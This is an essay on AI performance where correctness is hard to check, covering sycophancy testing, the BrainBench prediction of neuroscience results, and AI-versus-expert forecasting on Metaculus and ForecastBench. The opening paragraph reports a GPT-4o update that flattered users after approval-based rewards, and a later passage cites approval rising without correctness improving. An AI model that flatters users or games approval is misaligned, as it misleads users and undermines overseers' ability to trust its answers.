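In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it, so testing for approval could not have caught the problem. OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before future releases.

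Such a test needs questions with known answers. The user can state a wrong answer, and the developer can check whether the model accepts it, or train the model not to. This helps with legal or personal advice only if the habit carries over from questions that someone can check. Another approach is to help the judges, for example with a second model that criticises the answer. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

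### Choosing between a real result and an altered one

Yudkowsky argued that predicting text can be harder than writing it, and gave the results sections of scientific papers as an example. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) tested something close to this with a benchmark called BrainBench. Each question shows two versions of a recent abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, one with the real result and one with an altered result. Neuroscientists chose the version they thought was real. For the language models, the researchers counted the version with lower perplexity as the model's choice.

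The models were right about 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the neuroscientists. The researchers compared how well each model predicted the text with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it, and found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models were right more often when the difference in perplexity was large. A model with further training on neuroscience papers did better still.

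In this test, plausibility was a more accurate measure of correctness than expert judgement. This is hard to explain if a model's probabilities reflect only what people already believe about each question. The researchers suggest that models combine many noisy but related findings, more than one person could read.

The test is easier than predicting a result from scratch, because the model only has to choose between two versions of an abstract. The altered version might also contain small inconsistencies or unusual wording, much as the false answers in TruthfulQA differed in style from the true ones. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text in reverse order also did very well. This suggests that success doesn't depend on reading as people do, but it fits both explanations, since a model could learn either kind of pattern from reversed text. The "correct" version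 is also just the one that matches the published paper, whose result may not hold up.

### Forecasts against expert forecasters

Nobody can have written down the answer to a question about the future in advance. A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a persuasive explanation doesn't improve the score. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

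The best human forecasters set a demanding standard. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study of "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. They could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen, as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten experts ("Pros") with a team of the ten best AI systems ("bots"). In spring 2026, both teams answered the same 99 questions on subjects such as politics, economics and health, and the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. The table combines Metaculus's results with those Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and negative scores mean the Pros did better.

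| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | no |

The Pros still had an advantage individually. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

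On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Hindustan Times points out that the Cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, compares Cup results to exhibition matches. Comparing AI systems with the Pros is a stricter test.

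ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, provides similar evidence. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, the best of them from the company Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares continuously improving systems with old human forecasts. Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

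Half of the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. For these, forecasters receive the current market price, which summarises what many people think. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how much seeing the price helps. In the scores below, always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
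| --- | --- |
| ForecastBench's own simple AI systems, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same systems, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, who also saw the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The simple systems did worse than they would have done by copying the price they received. Of 527 entries, none clearly beat the price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A good score on these questions may therefore depend a lot on human judgement at the time. The simple systems also had no access to news, so their score without the price doesn't show what the best systems could do alone.

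Betting profits are evidence that some systems can beat the market price. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. But successful bettors are much more likely to make the news than those who lost.

### What search, voting and extra training add

These systems are language models combined with other programs, so their results don't measure what next-token training achieves alone. Search matters a great deal because a model's training text ends before the events in question. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's studies and other research, cites a live test in which removing search made one system's Brier score 3.6 times worse. *Telling the Future* describes a system that read election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters to predict the Pope's travel. Its advantage over people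 came partly from reading more, not necessarily from better judgement.

Scaffolds, the programs that guide a model through research and forecasting, add less. In autumn 2025, the five best systems with scaffolds beat a simple system using the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. The review equates this with about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* similarly puts general chatbots about six months behind specialised forecasters.

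Combining forecasts helps if the forecasters are good. In spring 2026, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

Developers can also adjust a system's probabilities to correct for past overconfidence or excessive caution. In one analysis, this improved the Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Others train models on questions whose outcomes are known. The company Mantic raised an open model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 this way, roughly matching Google's Gemini 3 Pro. That test used past questions, where information about the outcome can leak into the search results.

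It is hard to tell which of these methods improved the bots' forecasts in 2026. Metaculus's *What AI forecasting strategy works best* found no statistically clear link between any of 33 bot features and scores in spring, but it covered only about 42 bots, too few to rule out useful effects. Metaculus's own simple bots had finished in the top ten in earlier tournaments, including first place in early 2025, but none finished in the top ten in spring 2026. This suggests that better models brought most systems close to the experts, and that scaffolds then helped the best systems outperform the others.

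### A limit or slower progress?

In mathematics, where programs can check proofs, AI systems went from solving competition problems in 2024 to proving theorems in 2026 that no person had proved. Over the same period, they went from clearly worse than expert forecasters to about equal. Progress therefore looks slower where answers can't be easily checked, but progress in the two fields is hard to compare. Mathematicians can always attempt a harder theorem, while forecasters are limited by how predictable events are. For a fair coin toss, the best possible forecast has a Brier score of 0.25, which someone who knows nothing about coins can match. If experts and AI systems are both close to the limit of what anyone could predict, their scores will be similar for reasons unrelated to the systems' training on human text.

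Each outcome also provides much less information than a proof check. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time, and one forecaster always predicts 70% while another always predicts 60%. Their average Brier scores differ by only 0.01, and it takes about 340 questions for that difference to reach twice its standard error. Lean, by contrast, can settle whether a proof is valid in one run. Developers who train on outcomes therefore need far more examples, and each one may take months to arrive.

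The scores show no sign of a limit at the level of the average person. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the median member of the public fell from second place on ForecastBench to 22nd within about a year, as AI systems moved ahead. A limit at the level of the best forecasters is harder to rule out. The bot team's scores in spring and summer 2026 were both close to zero and did not differ meaningfully. We would expect such scores whether progress had stopped at expert level or the bots were about to overtake the Pros.

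When the correct answer never becomes known, as with most requests for advice, the data can't show either a limit on correctness or slower progress. Developers often measure improvement on such questions by human approval, which rose by 6 to 14 points in Wen and colleagues' experiments while correctness hardly changed.

Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Their forecasts over decades are largely untested.

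Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, and in September OpenAI announced its proof of one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. One such surprise is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. But if people and models rely on the same historical patterns, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging their forecasts won't remove those mistakes.
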